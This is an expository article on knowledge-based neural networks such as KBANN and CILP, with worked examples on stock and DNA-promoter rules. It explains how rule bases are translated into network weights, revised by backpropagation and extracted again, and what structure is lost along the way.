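# What is lost when a rule base is turned into a neural network and back

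## Revising a rule base through a neural network

A knowledge-based neural network starts from rules. Experts write down what they know about a task as if-then statements, and a program converts these into the connections and weights of a network. Training then adjusts the weights until the network's answers fit the training examples better than the rules did. A last step converts the trained network back into rules, so that people can read what has changed. The best-known method is KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks), which Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik developed at the University of Wisconsin around 1990.

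KBANN belonged to a wider effort in the 1990s to correct hand-written rules with data. In *A Recap of Early Work on Theory and Knowledge Refinement*, Mooney and Shavlik (2021) say the aim was for a program that had both the experts' rules and some examples to be more accurate than one that had only rules or only examples, especially when examples were few. KBANN often met that aim. The dispute has been over what is lost, because rules that enter the network with a clear structure may come out accurate but hard to recognise.

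### Rules and their errors

A domain theory, or rule base, is a set of rules that experts supply about one task. The small one below is for deciding whether to buy stock in a soft-drink company. It is shortened from an example in *Bias-Driven Revision of Logical Domain Theories* (Koppel, Feldman and Segre, 1994), a paper on correcting such rules.

- buy-stock if increased-demand and not product-liability
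- increased-demand if popular-product and established-market
- increased-demand if new-market and superior-flavor

Each line is a clause. The conclusion before "if" is the clause's consequent, and the conditions after it are its antecedents, all of which must hold. The rules are propositional, so every term is either true or false of the case at hand and no clause contains variables. Two of the clauses share the consequent *increased-demand*, and either is enough to establish it. So AND joins the conditions inside a clause, and OR joins clauses that have the same consequent. *Increased-demand* is also an intermediate conclusion, which the program derives and then uses as an antecedent in the first clause. The remaining terms are facts that someone supplies about the company, and any fact not listed as true counts as false.

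Suppose the stock of a company entering a new market with a drink of ordinary flavor was worth buying. The rules give the wrong answer because neither clause for *increased-demand* applies. They also classify a popular drink with a superior flavor in an established market as a purchase, although Koppel and colleagues list it among the cases where the investor should not buy. Their full theory, which has one more clause, gets four of six such cases wrong.

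One can repair the first error in many ways, such as deleting *superior-flavor* from the third clause, writing a new clause for this one company, deleting both conditions from the second clause, or deleting *increased-demand* from the first. Each repair gives the right answer for this company, but they differ greatly in what else they change. After the last one, the rule base would recommend every company with no liability problem. Theory revision is the problem of choosing among such repairs. Koppel and colleagues want the revised rule base to agree with the examples while staying "as faithful as possible to the original knowledge base".

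Expert rules usually contain errors of this sort. Towell and Shavlik, in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that hand-built programs usually assume a complete and correct theory, which is nearly unattainable for most real tasks. Even approaching one may take thousands of interacting rules. Such a rule set can be intolerably slow, and its maintainers can no longer predict all the effects of changing a single rule. But discarding the rules and learning from examples alone is also wasteful. Ourston and Mooney, in *Changing the Rules*, a 1990 paper on editing rules directly, argue that a learner with an approximate theory needs fewer examples than a learner with none.

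### Units, weights and training

A neural network consists of units joined by links. Each link has a weight, a number that may be positive or negative, and each unit has a bias, which acts as its threshold. A unit adds up the activations of the units that feed it, each multiplied by the weight of its link, and passes the result through the logistic function:

net input = Σ (weight × activation of the sending unit)

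activation = 1 / (1 + e^−(net input − bias))

A unit's activation is close to 1 when its net input is well above the bias and close to 0 when the input is well below it, so the unit can represent a conclusion that is true or false.

Suppose a unit represents *increased-demand* and receives links from *new-market* and *superior-flavor*, each with weight 4. With a bias of 6, two true facts give a net input of 8 and an activation of about 0.88, while one true fact gives a net input of 4 and an activation of about 0.12, so the unit computes AND. With a bias of 2, one true fact is enough for an activation of about 0.88, so the unit computes OR. In the network, the two logical forms differ only in the bias, which can also take any value between 2 and 6.

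Backpropagation is the usual way to adjust the weights and biases. The program runs an example through the network and compares the output with the correct answer. It then works backwards from the output to calculate how a small change in each weight and bias would affect the error. It moves each one a little in the direction that reduces the error, then goes on to the next example. It usually goes through the whole set of examples many times.

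No single training step adds or deletes a condition, but gradual changes to the weights and biases can have the same effect. For example, if training moves the AND unit above to weights of 7 and 1 and a bias of 5, *new-market* alone activates it and *superior-flavor* no longer matters. This is equivalent to deleting the *superior-flavor* condition, one of the repairs listed earlier.

### The promoter theory

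Most of the argument about KBANN refers to one small problem from molecular biology, which is to decide whether a sequence of 57 nucleotides contains a promoter. DNA is a chain of nucleotides of four kinds, written A, G, C and T. A promoter is a short stretch of DNA in front of a gene, where the protein RNA polymerase binds so that the cell can begin to read the gene. Positions in the sequence are numbered from the point where reading would begin. Fifty nucleotides come before that point and have negative numbers, and seven come after it.

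Michiel Noordewier, a colleague of Towell and Shavlik, drew up the domain theory from the biological literature. Its 14 clauses fall into five groups.

| Conclusion | Clauses | Conditions in each clause | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| promoter | 1 | 2 | contact and conformation |
| contact | 1 | 2 | minus-35 and minus-10 |
| minus-35 | 4 | 6, 6, 5, 5 | variants of TTGACA, about 35 nucleotides before the gene |
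| minus-10 | 4 | 4, 3, 6, 6 | variants of TATAAT, about 10 nucleotides before the gene |
| conformation | 4 | 3, 8, 8, 17 | scattered nucleotides thought to affect the twist of the DNA |

One of the minus-35 clauses, for instance, requires the sequence TTGAC starting at position −36, which counts as five conditions, one per nucleotide. Towell and Shavlik's published table contains 81 conditions. The computer file of the theory distributed with the data has two more in one of the conformation clauses, for a total of 83.

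The theory also contains redundant clauses. Any sequence with TTGACA at position −36 also has TTGAC there, so the longer clause adds nothing to the shorter one. Two more of the eight binding-site clauses are redundant in the same way. Towell and Shavlik (1993) explain in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* that the rules came from several sources and that they did not prune the overlaps.

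The dataset has 106 example sequences, 53 of them promoters from a published compilation. The other 53 are random pieces of a viral DNA fragment about 1,500 nucleotides long, which does not bind RNA polymerase and so presumably contains no promoter. *Molecular Biology (Promoter Gene Sequences)* (Harley, Reynolds and Noordewier, 1990), the dataset's public record, states that its purpose was to help evaluate KBANN.

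The original rules recognise none of the 53 promoters. They score 50 percent only because they reject every example and half of the examples are not promoters. The rules fail because Noordewier's sources describe promoters by consensus sequences, which list the most probable nucleotide at each position, and none of these nucleotides is present in every promoter. Even the dependable ones in the minus-10 region occur only about 85 percent of the time, according to Towell and Shavlik. Yet the rules require exact matches, and even the easiest way to satisfy them takes eleven matches at once: five for minus-35, three for minus-10 and three for conformation. If all eleven positions were 85 percent reliable and independent of one another, about one promoter in six would pass. None does, so some of the positions outside the minus-10 region are probably much less reliable.

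The theory is therefore much better than its score. Koppel and colleagues ranked the 106 sequences by how close each came to satisfying the rules, using default weights and no training, and 50 of the top 53 were promoters. Calling the top half promoters gives six errors. Harley and colleagues list four errors for the trained KBANN network, eight for an ordinary neural network and 19 for a program that learns decision trees. (Each of these learners trained on 105 sequences and predicted the one left out, 106 times.) The ranking had an advantage, because cutting the list in the middle uses the knowledge that half of the sequences are promoters. Still, the rules mostly needed tolerance for near misses, which a unit with a threshold provides almost automatically, so the promoter problem is well suited to KBANN. Koppel and colleagues call the theory "trivial" because it is so shallow, and atypical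 because it is too strict without also being too lenient, and they use it only because everyone else had.

### The round trip and the 1994 objection

The round trip is the whole path from rules to network and back. KBANN first builds a network with a unit for each conclusion in the rule base. It adds strong links wherever the rules contain a condition, and weak links to leave room for conditions the experts may have missed. Backpropagation then adjusts the strengths of all these links using the classified examples. Finally, a rule-extraction program works out which inputs make each unit of the trained network active and writes the result as a rule under the unit's original name. For promoters, 14 clauses become a network of about 3,000 links and then a new rule set that fits on half a page. The idea is still in use, and in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, d'Avila Garcez and Odense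 (2025) call it the neurosymbolic cycle because the extracted knowledge can go into a network again.

Koppel and colleagues discussed this route in one paragraph before presenting their own method, PTR, which edits the rules directly. They said that the route lacks "representational transparency". Their paragraph makes four criticisms, which should be considered separately because different evidence bears on each.

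One criticism of revising a rule base through a neural network is that the network does not preserve the structure of the rules while it revises them. A program that edits clauses can stop at any point and print the current rule base, whereas a network halfway through training has only weights. Towell and Shavlik largely conceded this in 1993, when they described going from interpretable rules to a "black-boxish" network and back, and they were working on a training procedure that would keep the rules readable throughout. D'Avila Garcez and Odense go further, arguing that although a network can be proved to contain the rules when it is built, they may disappear with enough training, and no mathematical guarantee prevents this.

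Koppel and colleagues also argued that "a great deal of structural information may be lost" in translating between the two forms. This loss would matter even if training did no damage, because an extracted rule simplifies the unit it describes. Towell and Shavlik acknowledge that extracted rules will miss some of the network's conclusions and add others, unless they copy every unit and link exactly, which would make them unreadable. Many weak links, each too small to mention in a rule, can together change the answer. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026), which proposes networks that convert exactly into logical formulas, describes KBANN and its relatives as leaving an "irreducible fidelity gap". Fidelity here is the share of cases in which the extracted rules and the network give the same answer. The gap varies from task to task, and whether it is large enough to worry about has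 to be measured.

Another complaint is that the round trip inherits the limits of both representations. The rules have to be propositional because KBANN's training method cannot handle variables. KBANN also excludes loops, in which a conclusion depends on itself, but only to keep training simple. Towell and Shavlik note that algorithms based on backpropagation can train networks with loops. The neural network adds its own weaknesses, chiefly slow training, which in the view of Koppel and colleagues made the method practical "for only very shallow domain theories". The promoter theory is shallow, as its longest chain of reasoning passes through three clauses. Shavlik (1994), in *Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, also saw a difficulty with depth, because a long chain of rules produces a network with many layers, and the error signal was thought to fade on its way back through them. This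 objection is weaker now that training networks with many layers is routine, though usually with other kinds of unit than KBANN's. Faster training does not remove the restriction to propositional rules.

The last criticism is that the revised theories tend to be significantly larger than the originals, but the counts only partly support either side. Koppel and colleagues cite an average of 10 clauses and 102 conditions for KBANN's promoter rules after training on 90 examples. The original had 14 clauses and 81 conditions, so the revised rules have fewer clauses but about a quarter more conditions. Towell and Shavlik reported that their rule sets had fewer rules with roughly the same number of antecedents, a generous description but hardly a false one. The disagreement is mainly about what should count as one rule. Many of KBANN's clauses are numerical, meaning that they hold when a weighted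 sum of their true conditions exceeds a threshold. One such clause can be equivalent to a long list of ordinary ones, and Koppel and colleagues are right that writing out the list would increase the totals substantially.

### Five kinds of structure

"Structural information" is too vague to measure because the term could describe at least five features of a rule base, and a revision can keep some of them while destroying others.

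- The names of intermediate conclusions. A biologist can assess a rule about *minus-35* because the name refers to a known region of DNA. The name goes on being useful only if the unit behind it still detects that region after training. Shavlik says as much: anyone who wants to reuse the labels has to make sure that training has not altered the match between symbol and unit.
- The boundaries between clauses. In the stock example, two separate pairs of facts lead to *increased-demand*. If all four facts fed a single unit with weights of 4 and a bias of 6, any two would activate it, including a popular product with a superior flavor, a combination that no expert proposed.
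- The AND/OR form. An expert's clause requires all of its conditions. An M-of-N rule, which holds when at least M of its N listed conditions are true, is neither a plain AND nor a plain OR unless M equals N or 1, and a numerical rule is further still from what the expert wrote.
- The pattern of dependence, meaning which conclusions rest on which. In the promoter theory, *contact* depends on the two binding sites and on nothing else. A revision that made it depend on *conformation* as well would change the biological claim, even if every prediction stayed the same.
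- The record of origin, which links each revised rule to the original rule it came from. Someone who approved the four minus-10 clauses last year will want to know what became of each of them.

The network represents some of these features more directly than others. Towell and Shavlik map final conclusions to output units, supporting facts to input units, intermediate conclusions to hidden units (the ones between input and output) and dependencies to weighted links. Names and dependencies therefore have explicit counterparts in the network. The AND/OR form survives only as a relation between weights and biases, both of which change during training. The record of origin has no counterpart in the mapping, but a reader can reconstruct it from a unit's place in the network as long as the unit still serves roughly its original purpose.

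Towell and Shavlik, by contrast, credit the change of representation itself for their results. As weights, rules can change in very small steps, and some conditions can count for more than others, whereas direct editing has to add or remove a whole condition at a time. They argue that this "more fine-grained refinement" is one reason why the rules they extracted for promoters were more accurate than those from the direct-editing method they compared, and that it is worth a small loss of readability.

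## From rules to weights

KBANN has to build a network that behaves like the rules before it can use examples to correct them. Towell and Shavlik divide this translation into seven steps. The three stock rules can illustrate all seven because they include a negated condition and two clauses for the same conclusion.

### The seven steps

The first step rewrites some of the rules. Where a conclusion has more than one clause, KBANN gives each clause with several conditions an intermediate term of its own. *Increased-demand* has two such clauses, so the program invents two terms, say *demand-1* and *demand-2*, and the rule base becomes:

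- buy-stock if increased-demand and not product-liability
- increased-demand if demand-1
- increased-demand if demand-2
- demand-1 if popular-product and established-market
- demand-2 if new-market and superior-flavor

The second step turns these rules into a network. Each term becomes a unit and each condition becomes a link, with the following settings:

- A link from an unnegated condition has weight w, and a link from a negated condition has weight −w.
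- A unit that joins its conditions by AND has bias (P − ½)w, where P is the number of unnegated conditions.
- A unit that joins alternative clauses by OR has bias w/2.

Towell and Shavlik normally use w = 4, which they "empirically found to work well". The stock network then has these values:

| Unit | Incoming links | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| demand-1 | 4 from popular-product, 4 from established-market | 6 |
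| demand-2 | 4 from new-market, 4 from superior-flavor | 6 |
| increased-demand | 4 from demand-1, 4 from demand-2 | 2 |
| buy-stock | 4 from increased-demand, −4 from product-liability | 2 |

When all the conditions of an AND unit hold, its net input is w/2 above the bias. If one condition fails, the net input drops by w, to w/2 below the bias. For a popular product in an established market with no liability problem, *demand-1* has an activation of 0.88, *increased-demand* 0.82 and *buy-stock* 0.78. With a liability problem, *buy-stock* drops to 0.06. These results agree with the rules, although the activation representing "true" gets weaker at each stage.

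The other five steps prepare the network to learn what the experts left out. In step three, KBANN assigns each unit a level, which is the length of its longest path back to an input. *Demand-1* and *demand-2* are at level 1, *increased-demand* is at level 2 and *buy-stock* is at level 3. Step four is optional and adds hidden units that correspond to no rule. The user has to specify how many to add and at which levels.

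Noordewier, Towell and Shavlik, in *Training Knowledge-Based Neural Networks to Recognize Genes in DNA Sequences*, needed unassigned hidden units for a second biological task, the splice-junction problem. The program has to decide whether the middle of a 60-nucleotide sequence is a donor site (where a stretch that the cell will cut out begins), an acceptor site (where such a stretch ends) or neither. The experts' rules described donors and acceptors but not the third category, so the researchers gave that category four of these units, each with links from every input.

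Step five adds inputs that no rule mentions but an expert thinks may matter. Suppose the analyst suspects that heavy advertising affects sales and adds it as a sixth fact. In step six, KBANN links every unit to every unit on the next level, giving the new links a weight of zero. Linking the six facts to *demand-1* and *demand-2* takes twelve links. The rules supply four, so KBANN adds eight, as many as the rules produced in total. Step seven adds a small random number to every weight and bias, because units that start out identical would otherwise receive identical corrections and never learn different things.

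The added links join only neighboring levels, so advertising can affect *buy-stock* only through *demand-1* or *demand-2*. If advertising affects the investment for a reason unrelated to demand, the trained network has to represent that effect through a unit named for demand.

In a larger rule base, the added links far outnumber the original ones. The promoter network has 228 inputs, four for each of 57 nucleotides, and twelve units for the clauses that mention nucleotides. Connecting every input to each of these units takes 2,736 links, and 77 of them come from the published rules.

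### Why clauses need units of their own

The rewriting in step one may look like bookkeeping, but the network cannot represent the rules without it. Suppose the four facts about demand fed *increased-demand* directly, with weights p, e, n and s for *popular-product*, *established-market*, *new-market* and *superior-flavor*, and a bias b. The two clauses require that

p + e > b and n + s > b,

so the four weights together must exceed 2b. But the rules do not allow a popular product in a new market to establish demand, nor a superior flavor in an established market. This requires that

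p + n ≤ b and e + s ≤ b,

so the four weights together cannot exceed 2b. No choice of weights and bias meets both requirements. Towell and Shavlik make the point about the bias alone, with rules of three and four conditions, but changing the weights does not help either.

The extra units therefore preserve the boundary between the two clauses, at least until training begins. They also give each clause a place in the network where someone can look for it later. If a conclusion has only one clause, as *buy-stock* does, the clause and the conclusion share a unit.

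A clause with a single negated condition also needs its own unit if it is one of several for the same conclusion, although in the 1994 description only clauses with more than one condition get one. If the clause "increased-demand if not recession" were added with a direct link of weight −4, the link could only lower the activation of *increased-demand*. The absence of a recession would leave the net input at zero, below the bias of 2, so the clause would never establish its conclusion. Noordewier and colleagues avoid this mistake in their small example by giving a clause with one negated condition an extra unit.

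### Does the new network agree with the rules?

Towell and Shavlik state that the new network gives exactly the same answers as the rules. They argue this informally. If three conditions have activations of about 1, they contribute about 3w, which is more than the bias of 2.5w. They refer to Towell's thesis, *Symbolic Knowledge and Neural Networks* (1991), for full proofs.

The claim would be true without qualification if the units were switches with outputs of exactly 0 or 1. Towell and Shavlik credit the translation of rules into such switches to McCulloch and Pitts and to Kleene, decades earlier, and claim only the training as their own. *Dimensions of Neural-symbolic Integration*, a survey of the field, describes a similar construction from 1994, in which Hölldobler and Kalinke showed that three layers of switches are enough to implement any set of propositional rules and two are not.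 KBANN uses the logistic function instead, whose output never quite reaches 0 or 1, because backpropagation uses the slope of a unit's output to calculate corrections and a switch has no slope.

The published settings are enough to calculate whether this matters. The calculation here is not taken from Towell and Shavlik's papers, and it counts a unit as active if its activation is above 0.5. With w = 4, the unit for a clause whose conditions are all true facts has an activation of 0.88, which is 0.12 short of 1. If its conclusion is a condition of another clause, the shortfall reduces the second unit's net input by 4 × 0.12, or about 0.48. An AND unit has a margin of only w/2 = 2, enough to absorb four such shortfalls. With five such conditions, the net input is 17.6 against a bias of 18, so the unit is about 0.4 below its threshold. Its activation is 0.41, so the network wrongly treats the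 conclusion as false even though all five conditions are true.

OR units can fail in the opposite direction. A clause with one unmet condition has an activation of 0.12 instead of 0. If five such clauses share a conclusion, together they contribute about 2.4, which exceeds the bias of 2, so the conclusion becomes active although none of the five rules applies.

Depth causes the same trouble with even shorter rules. When two-condition AND rules combine eight true facts in pairs, then the four results in pairs, and then the last two, the activations at the three levels are 0.88, 0.74 and 0.48, and the final conclusion is inactive. A proof for w = 4 would therefore need to severely restrict both how many conclusions can feed a unit and how many levels the rules can have. The earlier paper by Noordewier and colleagues shows weights of 3, which allow only two true intermediate conclusions in a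 clause.

These rule sets may be artificial. For the promoter theory, the network does give the right answer for every possible sequence, but only by a small margin. The weakest sequence that satisfies the rules produces an output activation of 0.55, and no sequence that breaks them produces more than 0.48. The overlap between the minus-35 clauses helps. A sequence that satisfies one clause usually comes within a nucleotide of satisfying others, which raises the activation of *minus-35* to at least 0.92. If the clauses had nothing in common, *minus-35* could be as low as 0.82, the output would drop to 0.46, and the network would reject a sequence that the rules accept.

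The splice-junction theory translates less well into weights. Its donor rule specifies the nucleotides at nine positions around the junction. Seven are fixed, but the third nucleotide before the junction can be A or C, and the third after it can be A or G. The rule also requires that no stop codon (TAA, TAG or TGA) begins at any of three places just before the junction. The sequence GTCAG-GTAAGT, with the hyphen marking the junction, satisfies the rule.

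In the network, however, the two variable positions have their own OR units with activations of 0.88, which together reduce the donor unit's margin by almost half. The stop-codon unit should be off, but three near misses raise its activation to 0.37, because CAG differs by one letter from TAG, and TCA differs by one letter from both TAA and TGA. Through a link with a weight of −4, this activation removes more than the rest of the margin. The donor unit ends at 0.40, below the cut-off of 0.5 that Towell and Shavlik use, so the network misses a donor that the rules recognise.

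Doubling the weight repairs every one of these cases.

| Case | Answer under the rules | Activation, w = 4 | Activation, w = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND of five true intermediate conclusions | true | 0.41 | 0.96 |
| OR of five clauses that each miss one condition | false | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Three levels of two-condition rules, all facts true | true | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| Weakest sequence that satisfies the promoter rules | true | 0.55 | 0.97 |
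| The donor sequence GTCAG-GTAAGT | true | 0.40 | 0.97 |

With w = 8, a true clause has an activation of 0.98. Each shortfall is then less than a sixth of what it was, and the margin doubles from 2 to 4, so an AND unit can take 27 true intermediate conclusions of this kind instead of four.

These discrepancies probably matter little for accuracy, because training begins at once and changes the weights. They matter more to someone who later asks what the training examples changed. If the untrained network already differs from the rules, some of the differences between the original and final rule bases come from the translation rather than the data. A quick way to check for this is to run the untrained network on the examples and compare its answers with those of the rules.

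### Why not simply use larger weights?

Larger weights make the network harder to train. Backpropagation multiplies the correction at each unit by the slope of the logistic function, which is a(1 − a) for a unit with activation a. The slope is greatest when a is 0.5 and close to 0 when a is near 0 or 1. For a unit whose input is w/2 above or below its bias, the slope is about 0.105 when w = 4 and 0.018 when w = 8. The correction is also multiplied by the weight of the link it passes through to the level below, so each level reduces it to 42 percent of its size when w = 4 and 14 percent when w = 8. After three levels, about 7 percent remains when w = 4 and 0.3 percent when w = 8.

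The slope is much smaller for clauses that are far from satisfied. If an AND unit misses three of its conditions, its slope is about 0.00005 with w = 4 and about 0.000000002 with w = 8. Many of the promoter clauses start this far from satisfied because the original rules are so strict, and their units can hardly learn from such examples.

Towell and Shavlik found that even with w = 4, the networks were too confident at the start. Standard backpropagation multiplies each correction by the slope of the unit's activation function, which is close to zero when the output is near 0 or 1, so the worst mistakes can be the hardest to correct. They replaced the usual squared error with cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. This cancels the slope factor for output units, and they found that both training time and accuracy on new examples improved. Hidden units still have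 the problem because their corrections are still multiplied by their slopes. KBANN's default weight is therefore a compromise between reproducing the rules and being able to revise them.

### CILP and a translation with a guarantee

A later method calculates how large the weights must be for the network and the rules to agree. *The connectionist inductive learning and logic programming system* (Garcez and Zaverucha, 1999) presented a system that later authors call CILP. *Neural-Symbolic Cognitive Reasoning* (D'Avila Garcez, Lamb and Gabbay, 2009) gives the full algorithm and a proof.

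CILP uses a single hidden layer, with one hidden unit for each clause. Conditions are input units and conclusions are output units. A term such as *increased-demand*, which is a conclusion of some clauses and a condition of another, has both an input unit and an output unit. A feedback link with a fixed weight of 1 runs from the output unit to the input unit. In the stock example, the first pass through the network derives *increased-demand*, the feedback link returns it to the input layer, and the second pass derives *buy-stock*. The passes continue until nothing changes.

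Activations run from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1. CILP chooses a number A between 0 and 1 (the book writes it A_min) and treats a term as true if its activation is above A and as false if it is below −A. Let k be the number of conditions in a clause, μ the number of clauses that share a conclusion, and M the largest k or μ anywhere in the rule base. A and the common weight W then have to satisfy two conditions:

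A > (M − 1) / (M + 1)

W ≥ (2/β) × [ln(1 + A) − ln(1 − A)] / [M(A − 1) + A + 1]

Here β sets the steepness of the activation function and is normally 1. The biases are

clause unit: (1 + A)(k − 1)W / 2

conclusion unit: (1 + A)(1 − μ)W / 2

These bounds come from the worst case in each direction. In the first, every true condition has an activation of only A, and the clause unit must still reach at least A. In the second, a single condition is just barely false while all the others are as strong as they can be, and the unit must fall to −A or below. The proof then applies the same two checks to the conclusion units. Each unit's output is therefore at least as clear as the weakest signal it can receive, so errors cannot build up as they do in KBANN. CILP also rounds each activation before feeding it back, so every new pass starts with values of exactly 1 or −1.

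A theorem shows that, for every propositional rule base, including those with negated conditions, one pass through the network computes exactly the conclusions that follow from the current facts by one application of the rules. *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-Symbolic Computing* (2022) restates this as an equation between the network's update and one application of the rules. It adds that if repeated application settles on a fixed set of conclusions, the network with feedback encodes the whole rule base. CILP therefore allows rules that depend on themselves as long as the process settles, while KBANN excludes all such rules.

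The book's example uses three clauses for which M = 3, so A must be above 0.5. The weight must be at least 6.931 when A = 0.6, but only 4.336 when A = 0.7. Raising A, and so requiring a clearer "true", can therefore lower the required weight, because a clearer signal loses less of the margin at the next unit.

KBANN's weights are on a different scale from CILP's. A weight of W between units that run from −1 to 1 has the same effect as a weight of 2W between units that run from 0 to 1, once the biases are adjusted, so KBANN's default of w = 4 corresponds to W = 2. With β = 1, CILP's lower bound is above 2 for every rule base, so KBANN's default never meets it. For the stock rules, the smallest weight CILP allows is about 3.1, or 6.2 on KBANN's scale. For the promoter theory, which has a clause with 17 conditions, it is about 5.6, or 11.2 on KBANN's scale.

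Meeting the bound is sufficient but not necessary for a network to reproduce its rules. The promoter network does so with w = 4, far below the bound, and a user who only wants to check one rule base can often use a smaller weight than the bound requires. D'Avila Garcez and Odense say that all methods that set the weights directly from the rules have a guarantee like CILP's, but the donor example shows that KBANN with its usual weight does not.

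CILP's larger weights bring back the training problem. França, Zaverucha and d'Avila Garcez (2013), in *Fast relational learning using bottom clause propositionalization with artificial neural networks*, found that the calculated weights could be so large that the slope tended to zero and the network could not train properly. Before training, their successor system, CILP++, divides each weight and bias by the largest weight in the network and by the square root of the number of units in the preceding layer.

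CILP++ scales the weights so that none is larger than 1. CILP's proof that the network agrees with the rules requires weights above a bound that is always greater than 2, so the proof no longer covers the network that goes into training. The CILP++ paper nevertheless describes the method as maintaining the integrity of the background knowledge. On the promoter data, the change made almost no difference to accuracy, which was 92.41 percent for CILP++ and 92.48 percent for CILP. Exact agreement between the network and the rules before training may not be worth much if the only aim is to classify new sequences well.

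### What has changed before the first example

Even a perfect translation into a network preserves only the rules' answers. The rules also contain distinctions that don't affect those answers, or don't yet, and the network loses several of these before training begins.

One thing lost is the difference between AND and OR. A unit with four unnegated conditions and w = 4 needs all of them if its bias is 14, any three if it is 10, any two if it is 6 and any one if it is 2. KBANN directly accepts rules that fall between AND and OR. In the splice-junction theory, for instance, a region counts as rich in pyrimidines (the nucleotides C and T) if at least six of ten positions contain one, and the corresponding unit has a bias of 5.5w. An expert who writes "and" makes a different kind of claim from one who writes "at least three of these", but in the network the two claims differ only in the size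 of the bias, and nothing keeps the bias at either value.

The network also doesn't distinguish definitions from guesses. The rule that TAA, TAG and TGA are stop codons is settled biology, while the rule that a donor site has nine particular nucleotides is a rough generalization. Both enter the network as weights of the same size, and training would change them equally readily. To prevent this, KBANN lets the user mark a rule as definitional, in which case it adds no extra links to that rule's unit and keeps the weights fixed.

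Noordewier and colleagues fixed the definitions of the stop codons and of the letters that stand for groups of nucleotides, which left only 12 of their 43 hidden units able to learn. This works well, but the original clauses aren't labelled as definitions or otherwise, so a user has to mark the definitions by hand. If the user forgets to mark one, training can change it.

The zero-weight links can add dependencies that the rules do not contain. In the promoter network, *conformation* is on the level just below *contact*, so step six links the two, although *contact* does not depend on *conformation* in the rules. The link has no effect at first, and a reader who ignores links near zero would not notice it, but training can strengthen it. KBANN has no way to record that an expert left a condition out deliberately. Except in definitional rules, it treats every omission as a possible oversight,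 which is sensible for an incomplete theory but wrong where the expert knew that two things were unrelated.

The ban on variables has a drawback even for rule bases that seem not to need them. In the splice-junction theory, Y means C or T. With variables, two clauses could define this for every position at once. Without them, the definition takes 120 clauses, two for each of 60 positions, and nothing in the network connects them. If these clauses were not frozen, training could change the meaning of Y at one position but not at the next. The promoter theory has the same weakness on a smaller scale. It lists TATAAT twice, starting at positions −14 and −13, and the two copies become separate units that training can revise in different ways.

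Shavlik (1992), in *A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, notes that rules with variables can require symbolic structures of unlimited size, whereas a trained network usually has a fixed number of units. CILP++ avoids this problem by turning relations between objects into true-or-false features before it builds the network, so the network still contains no variables.

Experts often know that some conditions are more dependable than others, but KBANN's rules cannot express this either. Every unnegated condition starts with the same weight. A biologist who knows which positions in TATAAT vary least cannot include that in the rules, so the network has to learn it from the training examples. Towell and Shavlik list this among the method's limitations. The loss is specific to KBANN's rule language, since other researchers, including Mahoney and Mooney, built networks from rules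 with certainty factors, which are numbers for how strongly a condition supports a conclusion.

Finally, the rules treat an unknown fact as false, whereas KBANN gives an unknown true-or-false fact an activation of 0.5. For a drink of unknown flavor in a new market, the rules give no increased demand. In the network, *demand-2* is exactly at its threshold, and *buy-stock* is also about 0.5. This is arguably the better answer, since nobody has said that the flavor is poor. But a unit can also be at 0.5 when all its facts are known, and the output for the weakest promoter sequence is close to that.

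*Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (2017), which uses related networks to model human reasoning, reserves a third truth value for "currently indeterminate", which it does not treat as a degree of truth. CILP likewise allows an activation between −A and A to count as unknown. A freshly translated CILP network produces no such values, but they can appear once training has changed the weights.

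## What training does to the inserted rules

Backpropagation adjusts all the weights and biases at once, regardless of which ones together encode a clause. It updates a weight from an expert's rule the same way as a link that KBANN added with an initial weight of zero, unless the user has frozen the rule as a definition.

### How one correction spreads

One of the minus-10 clauses in the promoter theory has only three conditions: T at position −12, A at −11 and T at −7. KBANN turns this clause into a unit with three weights of 4 and a bias of 10. If a training example is a promoter that meets the first two conditions but has a G at −7, the unit's net input is 8, which is below the bias, and the network's output is too low.

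Training changes the weight of each link into the unit by the learning rate, times the unit's share of the error, times the activation of the sending unit. The inputs are all 0 or 1, so every link from a nucleotide that is present gets the same increase, links from absent nucleotides do not change, and the bias falls by the same amount. The sequence has 57 nucleotides, so 57 weights rise. Two of them belong to the clause, and the other 55 are on links that KBANN added. If the same sequence came up again, the unit would be closer to its threshold, and about 95 percent of the improvement would come from nucleotides that the clause does not mention.

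The other eleven clause units also get corrections. At the start of training these all go in the same direction, because the rules contain no negations and every strong link on the way to the output is positive. The minus-35 and conformation clauses therefore loosen too, even if only the minus-10 clause caused the error. Backpropagation spreads the correction across all the clauses according to how much each affects the output, whereas a program that edits clauses has to select one to change.

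Many of the changes to the added links' weights later cancel out. A nucleotide that has nothing to do with promoters is about as common in the non-promoter sequences, and training on those lowers its weight again. But the dataset has only 106 examples, so the weights will still reflect some coincidences.

### From all three conditions to any two

Suppose that many such corrections leave the unit with weights of 4.5, 4.2 and 3.1 and a bias of 7. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

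| Conditions that hold | Activation before training | Activation after training |
|---|---|---|
| all three | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| T at −12 and A at −11 | 0.12 | 0.85 |
| T at −12 and T at −7 | 0.12 | 0.65 |
| A at −11 and T at −7 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| T at −12 only | 0.002 | 0.08 |

The unit used to require all three nucleotides, and now any two are enough. In the experts' notation, one clause has become three, each with two conditions. If the four nucleotides were equally common, the original clause would hold for one random sequence in 64 and the new rule for ten in 64.

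The weights changed little, by at most 0.9, and the new rule comes from the lower bias. With the new weights and the old bias of 10, the unit would still need all three conditions, but with the old weights and the new bias, it would need only two. Gradual changes in these numbers can also change the rule abruptly. If the weights stayed at 4, the bias could fall from 10 to 8.1 without changing which combinations activate the unit, but at 7.9 any two conditions would be enough.

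The added links can alter the rule further. Suppose that a sequence has the T at −12 but neither of the other two nucleotides, and that 30 of its remaining nucleotides have links with a weight of 0.1. Together these links add 3 to the net input, bringing it to 7.5 and activating the unit, so they substitute for a missing condition. Removing any one of them would leave the net input at 7.4, still above the bias.

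It is hard to say when such links are small enough to ignore. When Towell and Shavlik counted the conditions in trained networks, they left out links weaker than a hundredth of the unit's bias because these have little effect. For a bias of 7 the cut-off is 0.07, but 54 links just below it could together add almost 3.8, nearly as much as one of the original conditions. They blame weak links like these for some of the mistakes the networks made on new examples in tests with deliberately corrupted theories.

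### Does a unit keep the meaning of its label?

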